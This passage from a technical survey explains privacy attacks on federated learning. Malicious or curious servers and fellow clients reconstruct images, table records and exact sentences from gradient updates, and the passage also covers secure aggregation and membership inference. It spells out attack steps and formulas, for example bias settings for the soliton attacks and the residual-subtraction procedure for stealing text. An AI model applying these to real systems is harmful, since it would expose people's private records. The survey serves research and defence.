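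The attack could also mistake two very similar records for one. This is a particular problem with tables, because a wrong row of numbers can look as plausible as a correct one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added an algebraic test that certifies when a region contains a single record. The test also reduces the number of rounds needed, because the server can stop searching around that record.

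### Whole batches without tampering

An honest-but-curious server can't choose the weights, but it can use the pattern of zeros that ReLU produces. The first layer's weight gradients form a matrix $G = CX$ with one row per neuron, where $C$ contains the sensitivities and each row of $X$ is one input. The server knows only $G$, which infinitely many other pairs of matrices would also produce. But roughly half the entries of the true $C$ are zero, because neurons don't fire for every input, and a wrong $C$ will almost never have so many zeros.

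*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) searched for the right pair by random sampling and gave the first proof that a server that only watches can recover a whole batch exactly. Its running time grows exponentially with the batch size, so the attack was practical only up to about 25 inputs. *SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sampling with methods from dictionary learning, which tries to express data as combinations of a few unknown components. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of 65 almost perfectly, 41% of batches of 100 and no batches of 150. With 4,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of 150.

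Both methods need the batch to contain fewer examples than each input has values. Batches of photographs easily meet this condition, but batches of rows from a 20-column table usually don't.

*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) combines the same algebra with gradient matching. When several inputs make a neuron fire, its ratio is a blend of those inputs, with shares that add up to one. The ratios from many neurons therefore define a flat, low-dimensional region that contains all the inputs, and the attacker can search only there. For a batch of eight colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker would adjust seven numbers per image instead of about 150,000. The method doesn't depend on ReLU's zeros, and it clearly improved reconstructions in some settings but not all.

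### Peeling a batch apart

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi extended the subtraction in the worked example to whole batches, in a single FedSGD round. The server:

1. divides each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient to get a candidate input;
2. merges identical candidates, since several neurons often isolate the same input;
3. runs each candidate through its own copy of the network with every possible label, and accepts it if one label reproduces the bias gradients at the neurons that gave the candidate;
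4. calculates what the accepted inputs contributed to the whole first-layer gradient, and subtracts it;
5. returns to step 1, and stops when it can accept no new candidates.

Step 3 recovers the labels and also rejects blends, because no label gives the right bias gradients for a blend. If the server subtracted a blend by mistake, all its later calculations would be wrong.

The convex-hull limit applies only to the first pass. Once the server removes the corner points, some of the points that were inside become corners of the remaining set.

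Engineers have used the same procedure for decades in erasure codes, which let a receiver rebuild a message even if some packets never arrive. In a Luby transform (LT) code, each packet combines a random selection of the message's blocks. A packet with only one block reveals that block, and the receiver then removes it from the other packets, leaving some with only one unknown block. In the attack, the inputs correspond to the blocks and the neurons to the packets.

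The process stalls if no packet with a single unknown block remains. Michael Luby addressed this by specifying a distribution for the number of blocks each packet combines. In the ideal version for $B$ blocks, a share $1/B$ of the packets contain one block and a share $1/(i(i-1))$ contain $i$ blocks, so half contain two and a sixth contain three. The version used in practice, the robust soliton distribution, adds extra packets of certain sizes to make stalling less likely. The receiver then needs only slightly more packets than there are blocks. This guarantee doesn't apply to the attack, because it assumes that each packet's blocks are chosen at random, whereas the client's data determine which inputs activate a neuron.

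Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The table shows the share of inputs the passive attack recovered on eight datasets, for three batch sizes.

| Data | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
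| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The ImageNet result is therefore among the best of the eight, yet even there most images in a batch of 256 were not recovered. Recovery falls so steeply because the cascade stalls. In one batch of 256 images, successive passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images, and then no neuron isolated any of the remaining 195. Unusual images, often darker than the rest, were recovered first because they activated neurons that few other images did. All these tests used random first-layer weights, as at the start of training, so the figures may not hold for a network that has been training for some time.

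The active attacks keep the cascade going for longer by choosing the first layer's biases. A higher bias makes a neuron fire for more inputs, so the server can give the neurons roughly the spread that Luby's distribution calls for. Soliton-Free needs no auxiliary data. It assumes that pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are nearly independent, in which case $w_j \cdot x$ approximately follows a normal distribution whose mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ depend only on the weights. To make neuron $j$ fire for about $d_j$ of the $B$ inputs, the server sets

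$$b_j = -\mu_j - \sigma_j\, \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{B}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Soliton-Data uses one auxiliary batch instead. The server calculates $w_j \cdot x$ for each auxiliary input and places the threshold so that exactly $d_j$ of them make the neuron fire.

On CIFAR-10, the attacks recovered these shares of the batch:

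| Attack | 256 | 350 | 600 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 21.5% | 13.0% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Trap weights, with the cascade added | 40.5% | 22.6% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Soliton-Free | 90.5% | 69.1% | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Soliton-Data | 99.9% | 98.7% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The auxiliary batch made far more difference for the motion records. Soliton-Data recovered all of them in batches of up to 512, while Soliton-Free recovered only 11% of a batch of 300, probably because sensor readings don't fit the method's assumptions about pixels. The auxiliary batch came from the same dataset as the client's data, though not from the same records, so an attacker with less similar data would probably do worse.

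The passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi outperforms *SPEAR++* by less than they suggest. They describe *SPEAR++* as limited to about 65 inputs at the same width, but Bakarsky and colleagues counted only whole batches recovered almost perfectly, and they used a deeper network. They also used CIFAR-10, on which the cascade recovered two-thirds of the individual images in batches of 128. A wider layer also raises the limit of *SPEAR++* considerably. The cascade's clearer advantages are that it recovers the labels, confirms each input separately and doesn't need a batch smaller than the number of columns.

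### Networks that begin with convolutions

Convolutional networks usually have fully connected layers nearer the end. Dividing the gradients there gives the layer's input activations, which the attacker still has to turn back into an image. Boenisch and colleagues avoided this step by setting the earlier layers to pass the image through unchanged. This works only if the inputs contain no negative numbers, because ReLU turns those into zeros. Standard preprocessing makes about half of the input values negative.

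*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the image without changing the architecture. The malicious server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and makes the later ones pass their input through. It separates the images' activations by setting the thresholds of an existing fully connected layer as Fowl and colleagues did. Each activation is then a random mixture of pixels, with some values missing because of ReLU.

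To undo the mixing, the attacker uses the fact that images compress well. A photograph needs only a few large coefficients when written as a sum of wave patterns, as in a JPEG file. The attacker therefore looks for the coefficients $\alpha$ that explain the recovered activations $h$ with as few non-zero entries as possible:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\min_{\alpha} \; \|\alpha\|_1 + \left\| h - \mu (A\alpha + b) \right\|_2 .$$

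Here $A$ combines the known random weights with the wave patterns, $b$ is the layer's bias and $\mu$ is a scaling factor that roughly accounts for ReLU. The first term, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, favours solutions with many zeros. The attack needs no auxiliary images and assumes only that clients preprocess their inputs in the standard way.

On ImageNet, ARES reconstructed images with an average PSNR of 105 decibels for batches of 32, 91 for batches of 64 and 42 for batches of 256. For batches of 32 and 64, the reconstructions were visually indistinguishable from the originals. Fowl and colleagues' method scored 15 to 17 decibels, but Gong and colleagues ran it without the inserted layer it was designed for, so it lost the negative half of its inputs. The network had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so the results are little evidence of how the attack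 performs on deeper ones. To work against secure aggregation, ARES also needs the server to send different models to different clients.

### Why the sceptical results can also be right

The attack failures that Valadi and colleagues report on modern vision models don't contradict these exact recoveries, because the networks differ. The vision models begin with convolutions or small patches, so no first-layer neuron receives the whole image, and dividing a neuron's gradients doesn't reveal that image. Valadi and colleagues also assumed an honest server, whereas ARES gets past the convolutions only by replacing their weights.

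Local training also affects exact recovery, as it does gradient matching. The cascade and both of Diana and colleagues' attacks assume FedSGD. Exact division and subtraction no longer work once a client has taken several steps at weights the server never saw. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg to future work.

FedAvg doesn't fully protect clients. Bakarsky and colleagues attacked clients that each made 15 passes over 150 images in batches of 30, or 75 steps in total. They recovered good copies of 92% of the batches, by a looser standard of 25 decibels. The layers had 4,000 neurons, and a small step size kept the weights close to the ones the server sent out. Gong and colleagues adapted ARES to FedAvg, with local batches of eight skin-lesion images. Its reconstructions scored about twice as many decibels as those from Fowl and colleagues' method.

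The sceptical results are therefore reassuring for large image models, but not for fully connected networks trained on tabular data, which have the kind of first layer these attacks need. Hospitals or banks that train such networks may also be tempted to send one gradient per round, because they have few partners and good network connections.

### Whether clients can spot a tampered model

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that attacks by malicious servers can't be both highly effective and hard to detect. An inserted layer is the easiest change to stop. If the client's software defines the architecture itself, the usual loading functions raise an error or ignore the extra layer. Convolutions that pass the image through are also easy to spot, because one entry of each filter is far larger than all the others together. Wang and Li's quick check covers only the first convolutional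 layer, where ARES uses random weights, so a client would have to extend it to the later convolutional layers to catch ARES.

Another existing check measures whether one example dominates the gradient. When Wang and Li tested it on Fowl and colleagues' inserted layer, it missed the attack. The score stayed near 0, below the alarm level of 1, because the attack exposes many images at once.

They propose a more general test. Before training, the client takes five practice steps on 128 of its own examples. After each step, it records the mean, spread and largest value of the weights and biases in the layers that attackers usually target, along with the outputs of any batch-normalisation layers. It then calculates how many standard deviations each figure is from its recent values, and refuses to take part if any figure is too far away. The test took less than a second on a desktop computer with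 a powerful graphics card, but would presumably take longer on a phone.

The published evidence for it is thin. The detailed results cover one network, ResNet-18, and one attack, in which the server manipulates the final layer to single out one example. The score for the biases reached almost 100 billion, compared with a peak below 4,000 for an honest model over many rounds of training. But the scores for the weights were around 30 and 2,000, within the honest range, so the alarm depended on the biases. Wang and Li give no rate of missed attacks or false alarms, and their paper predates ARES and the soliton attacks. Less conspicuous manipulations exist, but Wang and Li expect modern normalisation layers and several local steps to weaken them.

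Clients can't detect an honest-but-curious server by inspecting the model, because the server hasn't tampered with it. Against *SPEAR++* or the passive cascade, they have to change what they send back, most obviously by adding noise. Diana and colleagues call noise added by each client the only robust defence they know of against their own attack. How well it protects clients depends on the amount of noise. *SPEAR++* still gave good copies of 88% of batches of 150 when the noise was about a tenth the size of a typical gradient entry. With noise set for $\varepsilon = 10$, ARES reached about 20 decibels on ImageNet batches of 32, roughly what Geiping and colleagues got from a single image with no defence. Gong and colleagues found that stronger noise made the trained model much less accurate.

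## Another participant: recovering clients' sentences from the shared model

A client that receives two successive versions of the shared model can work out the other clients' average update, because it knows what it sent itself. Suppose $c$ clients take part in round $t$ and client $k$ sends the gradient $g_k$. If every client counts equally, the server calculates the average $\bar{g}$ and uses it to update the weights:

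$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_c}{c}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \bar{g} .$$

The attacker, client $a$, subtracts the new weights from the old ones and divides by $\eta$ to get $\bar{g}$. It then multiplies by $c$ to turn the average into a total, removes its own gradient and divides by the number of other clients:

$$R = \frac{c\,\bar{g} - g_a}{c-1} .$$

If five clients take part and one entry of the average gradient is 4, the total for that entry is 20. If the attacker's own entry is 8, the other four clients contributed 12, which averages to 3. The residual, $R$, is the list of these averages for every entry of the gradient.

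An honest-but-curious client can recover other clients' sentences without breaking any rules. It needs to know the step size and the number of clients, which partners in a small project would usually know. It also needs the next version of the model, which a phone that takes part only once may never receive.

### Early attacks by participants

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) introduced the first well-known attack from this position. A malicious participant trains an image generator against the shared model instead of using subtraction. Suppose the victim has pictures of class $a$ and the attacker has none. The attacker trains the generator until the shared model classifies its output as $a$, then adds these fakes to its own training data under a different label. In later rounds, the victim's training has to separate the real pictures from the fakes, so the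 shared model learns finer details of class $a$, which improve the generator.

The attacker needs only the list of labels, not auxiliary images. Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits and on photographs of 40 people. Differential privacy for individual records didn't stop it, because the attack works whenever the model learns to recognise the class.

Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, objected that the generator produces typical members of a class, not training records. In the face data, each class was one person, so a typical member looked like the victim's photographs. On a gender classifier, the same attack produced a generic female face. The attack also assumed that one participant held all the data for the target class, and Melis and colleagues knew of no deployment where this was the case.

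Their own attacks used the residual. For property inference, the attacker needs auxiliary data labelled with the property of interest. It computes updates on batches with and without the property, trains a classifier to tell the two apart, and applies the classifier to the residual. While a model was learning to classify gender, the attacker could detect whether a particular person appeared in a batch of photographs, even if half the pictures showed other people. The attack scored 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also identified the reviewed doctor's specialty every time from updates computed on healthcare reviews.

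More participants made the attack harder. On images, it weakened beyond about a dozen participants, but on reviews the attacker could still identify many review authors with 30 participants. Sharing only part of each gradient didn't prevent the leak. Differential privacy for each participant's whole dataset would have limited the leak, but the model failed to learn under it with so few participants.

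### Why text gradients leak

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's embedding table has one row of numbers for each token, and the model looks up that row whenever the token occurs. The non-zero rows of the table's gradient therefore show which tokens occurred, but not their order. McMahan and colleagues pointed out this leak in 2016. Some models, including GPT-2, also use this table to predict the next token. This gives nearly every row a non-zero gradient, so the non-zero rows no longer show which tokens occurred.

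Gradient matching works badly on text because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted slightly. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a test that an honest-but-curious server can apply to each token separately, without using the embedding table's gradient.

Inside the model, each token is a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the hidden dimension. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row for each of the $b$ tokens in the batch. The first attention layer, which lets tokens draw on information from one another, begins by multiplying $Z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $Q = ZW$. The chain rule gives

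$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q} .$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors. If $b$ is smaller than $d$, and the columns vary enough, they span exactly the same subspace as the tokens do. The server can then take any token in the vocabulary, at any position, and measure how far its vector $z$ lies from that subspace:

$$\text{distance}(z) = \left\| z - Pz \right\|_2 ,$$

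where $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace. The distance is zero, apart from rounding errors, for tokens in the batch, and almost certainly larger for the rest.

The server uses the second attention layer to put the tokens in order, because that layer's inputs combine each token with the ones before it. It extends each partial sentence by one token, runs the result through the first part of the model and applies the same test to the second layer's gradient. This works well for models that process text from left to right. In models such as BERT, each token's vector also depends on later tokens, so the server has to try whole sentences, which soon becomes too slow.

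*DAGER* recovered batches of eight short sentences from GPT-2 perfectly. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words the reconstruction and the original share, was 100. An attack that combined gradient matching with a language model scored 8.9.

### Too many tokens

The test fails once $b$ reaches $d$. If $d$ were 3, the vectors of two tokens would span a plane, and a wrong token's vector would be very unlikely to lie in it. The vectors of three tokens would span the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary would pass.

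On film reviews, *DAGER* scored 98 for batches of 32 on GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768. It scored 3 for batches of 64 and zero for batches of 128. On LLaMa-2 7B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, it still scored 99.7 for batches of 128, so larger models leak more.

This limit matters much more to a client than to a server that sees individual updates, because the residual mixes the tokens of all the other clients. If four clients each have 32 sentences of 16 tokens, together they contribute 2,048 tokens.

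Two server-side attacks from 2026 improve on *DAGER*. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses a softer version of *DAGER*'s test to choose likely tokens and builds candidate sentences from them. The server then repeatedly picks the candidate whose gradient best matches what remains of the mixed gradient, refits the contributions of all the candidates chosen so far, and subtracts them. On long film reviews and GPT-J-6B, *SOMP* scored 76 for batches of 16, compared with 32 for *DAGER*. The main results label these scores ROUGE-L, which rewards words in the right order, but the appendix labels identical figures for smaller batches ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words. The batches of 16 could contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice GPT-J's hidden dimension, so the method can probably recover some text beyond the limit, although its published examples contain repeated and wrong words.

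*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) gradually adjusts token vectors until they lie as close as possible to the subspaces at 15 layers, then picks the nearest real tokens. This method tolerates small errors that ruin a pass-or-fail test. With gradients in BF16, a common low-precision number format, *TIGER*'s ROUGE-1 score fell only from 99 to 95, while *DAGER* recovered nothing. But *TIGER* has the same limit on the number of tokens, and Kalikman and colleagues tested it on at most 256.

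### Recovering sentences from the residual

In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed how an honest-but-curious client can recover exact sentences beyond this limit. The client computes the residual and then:

1. lists the tokens that occur in it;
2. builds candidate sentences from those tokens;
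3. checks which candidates were really in the training data;
4. subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from the residual;
5. returns to step 1 with what remains, and stops when a pass confirms nothing new.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi applied this recover-and-subtract idea to batches of images, but text needs different ways of finding and checking candidates.

In step 1, the client reads the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient. In one test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, this found 866 of 921 tokens, with no false positives.

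Step 2 uses the output table, which has a row for each token the model can predict. Training on a sentence pushes the row for the correct next token towards the hidden state, the vector that represents the text so far. If $o_v$ is the residual's row for token $v$, then

$$-o_v = \sum_{x \text{ followed by } v} \alpha_x h_x \;-\; \sum_{x} \alpha_x\, p(v \mid x)\, h_x ,$$

where $x$ runs over the beginnings of training sentences, $h_x$ is the hidden state after $x$, $p(v \mid x)$ is the model's probability that $v$ comes next, and $\alpha_x$ is a positive weight. The second sum is a background that affects every row, and the client filters out most of it. Suppose the client has guessed the beginning "Please call me". It calculates the hidden state for those words and looks for tokens whose rows point in a similar direction. It also favours tokens that the language model considers likely, and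 at each step it keeps only the few best partial sentences.

The attack recovered 100 of 128 sentences in a test. It recovered 48 without the language model's preference for likely tokens and none without the comparison of directions, so that preference alone does not explain the recoveries.

For step 3, the client computes the gradient that a candidate would produce. For each distinct token $v$ in the candidate, it compares the row $g_v$ of that gradient with the residual's row $r_v$. If $v$ occurs in no other sentence, the two should differ only by a factor $\beta$, the sentence's weight in the average, which the client estimates as

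$$\beta_v = \frac{\langle g_v,\, r_v \rangle}{\|g_v\|^2} .$$

The client makes a second comparison, using gradients at the output of the model's first block. It accepts the sentence if at least three tokens pass both tests and give nearly the same $\beta$, and one of them is near the end. The last condition rules out sentences that are only partly right.

A common word such as "the" will usually fail these tests, because its row combines many sentences. Most of the evidence therefore comes from rare tokens. Names are often rare, so some sensitive sentences may be easier to confirm.

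Subtraction helps for the same reason. Once the client removes a confirmed sentence, some tokens that sentence shared with others occur in only one remaining sentence. In the test with 128 sentences, the client confirmed 51 on the first pass and found another 49 over seven more passes.

### Why the model's design matters

The second comparison in step 3 depends on how the model's blocks are arranged. In the Pythia models and GPT-J, each block runs its attention layer and its feed-forward layer side by side on the same input. The first feed-forward layer therefore receives each token before attention has mixed it with its neighbours. Its activations $a_v$ depend only on the token $v$, and the client can calculate them from the shared weights. The layer's gradient is then

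$$G_{\text{ff}} = \sum_{v} d_v\, a_v^{\top} ,$$

where $d_v$ adds up the gradients at the block's output for every occurrence of $v$. Since $d_v$ is the only unknown, the client can solve for it and compare it with the value that a candidate sentence would produce.

The solution is unique only if the number of distinct tokens is no greater than the width of the feed-forward layer, so "the" counts once even if it occurs 200 times. *DAGER*'s limit applies to the total number of tokens, including repeats, and is set by the hidden dimension, which is usually much smaller than the feed-forward width.

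Most language models place the feed-forward layer after attention, so the client cannot calculate the layer's inputs from single tokens. Shrikanth and colleagues tried a reduced version of the attack on GPT-2, which has this design. Across three datasets and four settings, the attack accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them exact. On Mistral-7B, a larger model of the same type, it recovered seven of 32 very short sentences.

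### How much it recovered

The main experiments used Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B. The data were film reviews, emails from the energy company Enron and biomedical articles from PubMed. Between four and 32 other clients each contributed eight to 128 short passages, usually of eight or 16 tokens.

Shrikanth and colleagues' headline result is that the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly when the residual contained up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. Results varied with the data and fell quickly as the total grew. On Pythia-160M, with 16 tokens per sentence, the attack recovered:

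| Data | 128 sentences (2.7 times the hidden dimension) | 512 sentences (10.7 times) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 8% |
| Enron emails | 96% | 9% |
| PubMed articles | 91% | 15% |

Recovery was similar whether the sentences came from more clients or from larger batches. For 512 film-review sentences of eight tokens, it was 43% with more clients and 41% with larger batches.

The attack was less accurate on longer passages. With 32 Enron emails, it recovered everything at up to 48 tokens per email, but only 80% of the sentences it accepted were correct at 64 tokens and 67% at 96. The claim of 100% precision in the paper's abstract therefore holds only for short texts.

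The comparison with earlier attacks also needs care. Shrikanth and colleagues report that *DAGER* and *SOMP* recovered no sentence exactly in any setting, even below the token limit. But when a model is trained to predict the next token, *DAGER* cannot recover the last token of a sentence, so it never recovers a sentence exactly, even if it recovers the rest. Shrikanth and colleagues also had to write their own version of *SOMP*. The new attack was still better in almost every setting on measures that give credit for partial recovery.

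Another reason for caution is that Pythia and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes Enron emails and PubMed articles. The models may therefore have predicted those sentences unusually well, which would help with step 2. The attack would not have this advantage on a hospital's private notes.

### Several local steps

In their description of the attack, Shrikanth and colleagues treat each client's update as a single raw gradient, as in FedSGD, but they report the same recovery in 20 FedAvg settings that vary the number and size of local steps. This could happen if the steps were small, because a sentence's gradient barely changes when the weights barely move. Large enough steps should break the exact match that step 3 of the attack relies on.

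In the server-side results on GPT-2, *DAGER*'s score fell modestly with a larger step size, from 95 at 0.0001 to 84 at 0.0005. Each client made ten passes over 16 film reviews in batches of four, or 40 steps. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, generally uses small steps like these, so local training may protect text less than it protects images.

The amount of text may protect clients more. A hospital that takes many local steps would normally train on many records, all of which would contribute to the same update. Increasing the text from 128 to 512 sentences cut recovery to 15% or less on Pythia-160M.

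The attack's success also depends on how the server applies the average. The client recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, because FedAdam rescales each entry of the update and, in the first round, leaves little more than its sign. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work.

### Adapters

Many organisations fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training adapters, small add-ons that need far less memory and communication than training all the weights. LoRA, the most common kind, replaces the original matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + AB$. Only $A$ and $B$ change, and their shared dimension $r$, called the rank, is small.

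The November attack needs gradients for the embedding table, the output table and the first feed-forward layer. Training with adapters usually freezes at least the two tables, so the attack wouldn't work as designed.

*DAGER* can use the gradient of $A$ instead, but only if the number of tokens is smaller than the rank $r$. With a rank of 256 and batches of four film reviews, it scored about 95 on LLaMa-3.1 8B. With a rank of 16, a single sentence of 16 tokens would be too long. If a client sees only the sum of several partners' updates, their combined number of tokens would almost always exceed the limit.

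Adapters on image models can also leak data to a server. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* adds trainable position markers to every layer of a vision transformer, so the gradient reveals where each patch belongs in the image. This raised the PSNR of reconstructed CIFAR-10 images by about 10 decibels. The paper describes the server as honest-but-curious, even though the server chooses an architecture that makes the attack easier. A fellow client can't choose the architecture or see another client's individual update.

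### Noise, and hiding updates from the server

When Shrikanth and colleagues added random noise to the shared gradient, recovery fell from 100 of 128 sentences to none at every noise level they tried. Clipping, which limits the length of a gradient, made no difference on its own.

The result for noise offers limited reassurance, since the attack may have failed only because its test for exact matches is too strict. *DAGER* also recovers nothing from noisy gradients, but *TIGER*, which uses the same information more flexibly, scored 71 on single 16-token passages at a noise level that hardly affected the model's accuracy. It scored only 19 with eight passages, so a client would have a harder task when the residual combines many passages.

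The guarantee of differential privacy doesn't depend on the attacker's method. To protect against a fellow client, who sees only the new model, a trusted server only needs to add noise to the combined update. But a guarantee for each record doesn't prevent property inference about a client's whole dataset.

Secure aggregation doesn't stop a client from recovering other clients' sentences, because the residual formula uses only the combined update. Hitaj and colleagues made a similar point about Google's protocol in 2017. Encrypting the updates has the same weakness, because clients must read the new model to train it.

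Combining the updates hides which client a sentence came from, unless there are only two clients. But the text itself may reveal the client. The Enron sentences that Shrikanth and colleagues recovered included full names, a home address and telephone numbers.

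## Secure aggregation: what the sum of updates still reveals

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server's operator can't simply invert one client's gradient. But the protocol doesn't limit how much the sum reveals. It also doesn't check how clients compute their updates, and a malicious server can strongly influence that computation.

### Masks that cancel

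*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) described the protocol that many later ones build on. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its value, and the higher-numbered client subtracts it.

Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 9. The mask is 3 for clients 1 and 2, 4 for clients 1 and 3, and −2 for clients 2 and 3. They send:

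- client 1: 5 + 3 + 4 = 12;
- client 2: 7 − 3 + (−2) = 2;
- client 3: 9 − 4 − (−2) = 7.

The server adds 12, 2 and 7 to get 21, which is the sum of the private values because each mask is added once and subtracted once. It can't work out the individual private values, because clients holding 1, 10 and 10 would have sent the same three numbers if their masks had been 5, 6 and −3.

In the real protocol, the arithmetic wraps around at a large number $R$, as hours do at 12, and the clients draw masks uniformly at random from the whole range. The masked values the server sees are then equally likely for every set of private values with the same sum.

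An update needs a mask for every entry, and exchanging masks of that length would use a lot of bandwidth. Each pair of clients instead agrees on a short secret, called a seed, using Diffie-Hellman key agreement. This method lets two parties derive a shared secret from messages that anyone may read. Both clients then expand the seed into a full-length mask with a pseudorandom generator. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit entries, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would with no protection. Each client's work grows in proportion to the number of clients. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a later protocol in which this work grows much more slowly.

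### Clients that drop out

If client 3 loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the server gets 14 instead of 12, the sum of the remaining private values. The extra 2 comes from client 3's masks, 4 and −2, which no longer cancel. To prepare for dropouts, each client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every other client. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. The surviving clients send their shares of client 3's key to the server, which uses them to recompute and remove the two masks.

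This creates a new problem if client 3 was only slow and its 7 still arrives. The server now knows the masks, so it can calculate 7 + 4 − 2 = 9, which is client 3's private value. A dishonest server could get the same result by pretending that client 3 had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each client add a second mask of its own, and split the seed for that mask into shares too. If client 3's own mask is 6, it sends 13, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 15. The other clients give the server shares of client 3's key if it dropped out, or shares of its own mask's seed if it survived, but never both. In full, client $u$ with update $x_u$ sends

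$$y_u = x_u + G(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} G(s_{uv}) - \sum_{v < u} G(s_{uv}) \pmod R ,$$

where $G$ is the pseudorandom generator, $b_u$ is the client's own seed and $s_{uv}$ is the seed it shares with client $v$.

### How many clients may collude

Clients who collude with the server can tell it their own values. If clients 1 and 2 reveal their values, 5 and 7, the server subtracts them from the sum, 21, and gets client 3's value, 9. No protocol that reveals an exact sum can prevent this. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that an honest-but-curious server colluding with fewer than $t$ clients learns only the sum of the other clients' values.

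A dishonest server might tell some clients that client 3 dropped out and others that it survived, to collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, the version of the protocol for dishonest servers has each client sign the list of survivors and release its shares only after seeing at least $t$ valid signatures on the same list. This requires an extra round of messages and a trusted directory of the clients' public keys, without which the server could invent clients.

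*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), a workshop version of the protocol, set the threshold $t$ at more than half the clients for a server that follows the protocol. The threshold rises to two-thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four-fifths if it can also read some clients' memory. A high threshold also acts as a minimum group size, but the round fails if fewer than $t$ clients finish. Newer protocols still assume a limit on collusion. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) gives an example in which at most two of five clients may collude with the server.

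### A server that only watches

Many papers have assumed that the sum hides each client's update from an honest-but-curious server, at least within a single round. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* by treating the other clients' updates as noise. The server receives $z = x + y$, where $x$ is one client's update and $y$ is the sum of the others. It knows that $x$ is either $x_A$ or $x_B$ and has to decide which.

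The sum of many independent updates roughly follows a normal distribution. The server can simulate training on similar data to estimate the distribution's mean and its covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the entries vary together. It then subtracts each candidate from $z$ and checks which remainder looks more like a typical sum of the other clients' updates. How often it succeeds depends on

$$\Delta = \sqrt{(x_A - x_B)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x_A - x_B)} ,$$

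the distance between the candidates, measured relative to the noise. If the noise is exactly normal and the server balances its two kinds of error, it is wrong about 31% of the time when $\Delta = 1$ and about 2% of the time when $\Delta = 4$.

For a model with $d$ weights and $n$ other clients, Ngo and colleagues argue that the most distinguishable pair of updates has

$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n} .$$

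A model with more weights gives the server more evidence, and adding clients makes that evidence noisier. Under this bound, keeping $\Delta$ at 1 or below takes at least four clients per weight, or four million clients for a model with a million weights. A training round on phones typically has at most 5,000 clients.

The experiments used tiny models and the first round of FedAvg, with 60, 70 or 90 of 100 clients taking part. On ADULT, a table of about 30,000 census records, the model had 210 weights. The server could keep both error rates as low as 0.5% at the same time. Ngo and colleagues cite a scale on which 7% for both already counts as no privacy. Going from 60 clients to 90 made little difference. On handwritten digits, where the model had 7,850 weights, the server made even fewer errors. The sum on ADULT failed to meet differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 7$, even with $\delta$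 as large as 0.1.

These numbers don't mean that a server can find one person's record in a sum. The server was choosing between two whole updates, and Ngo and colleagues picked the most distinguishable pair they could find among thousands of simulated ones. Two updates that differ by a single record would usually be much closer together. The server also simulated 25,000 updates from the same data the clients used, which a real operator might not be able to do. Other choices favoured the clients, since later rounds would give the server more information. But the result does refute the idea that adding up updates gives a guarantee comparable to differential privacy.

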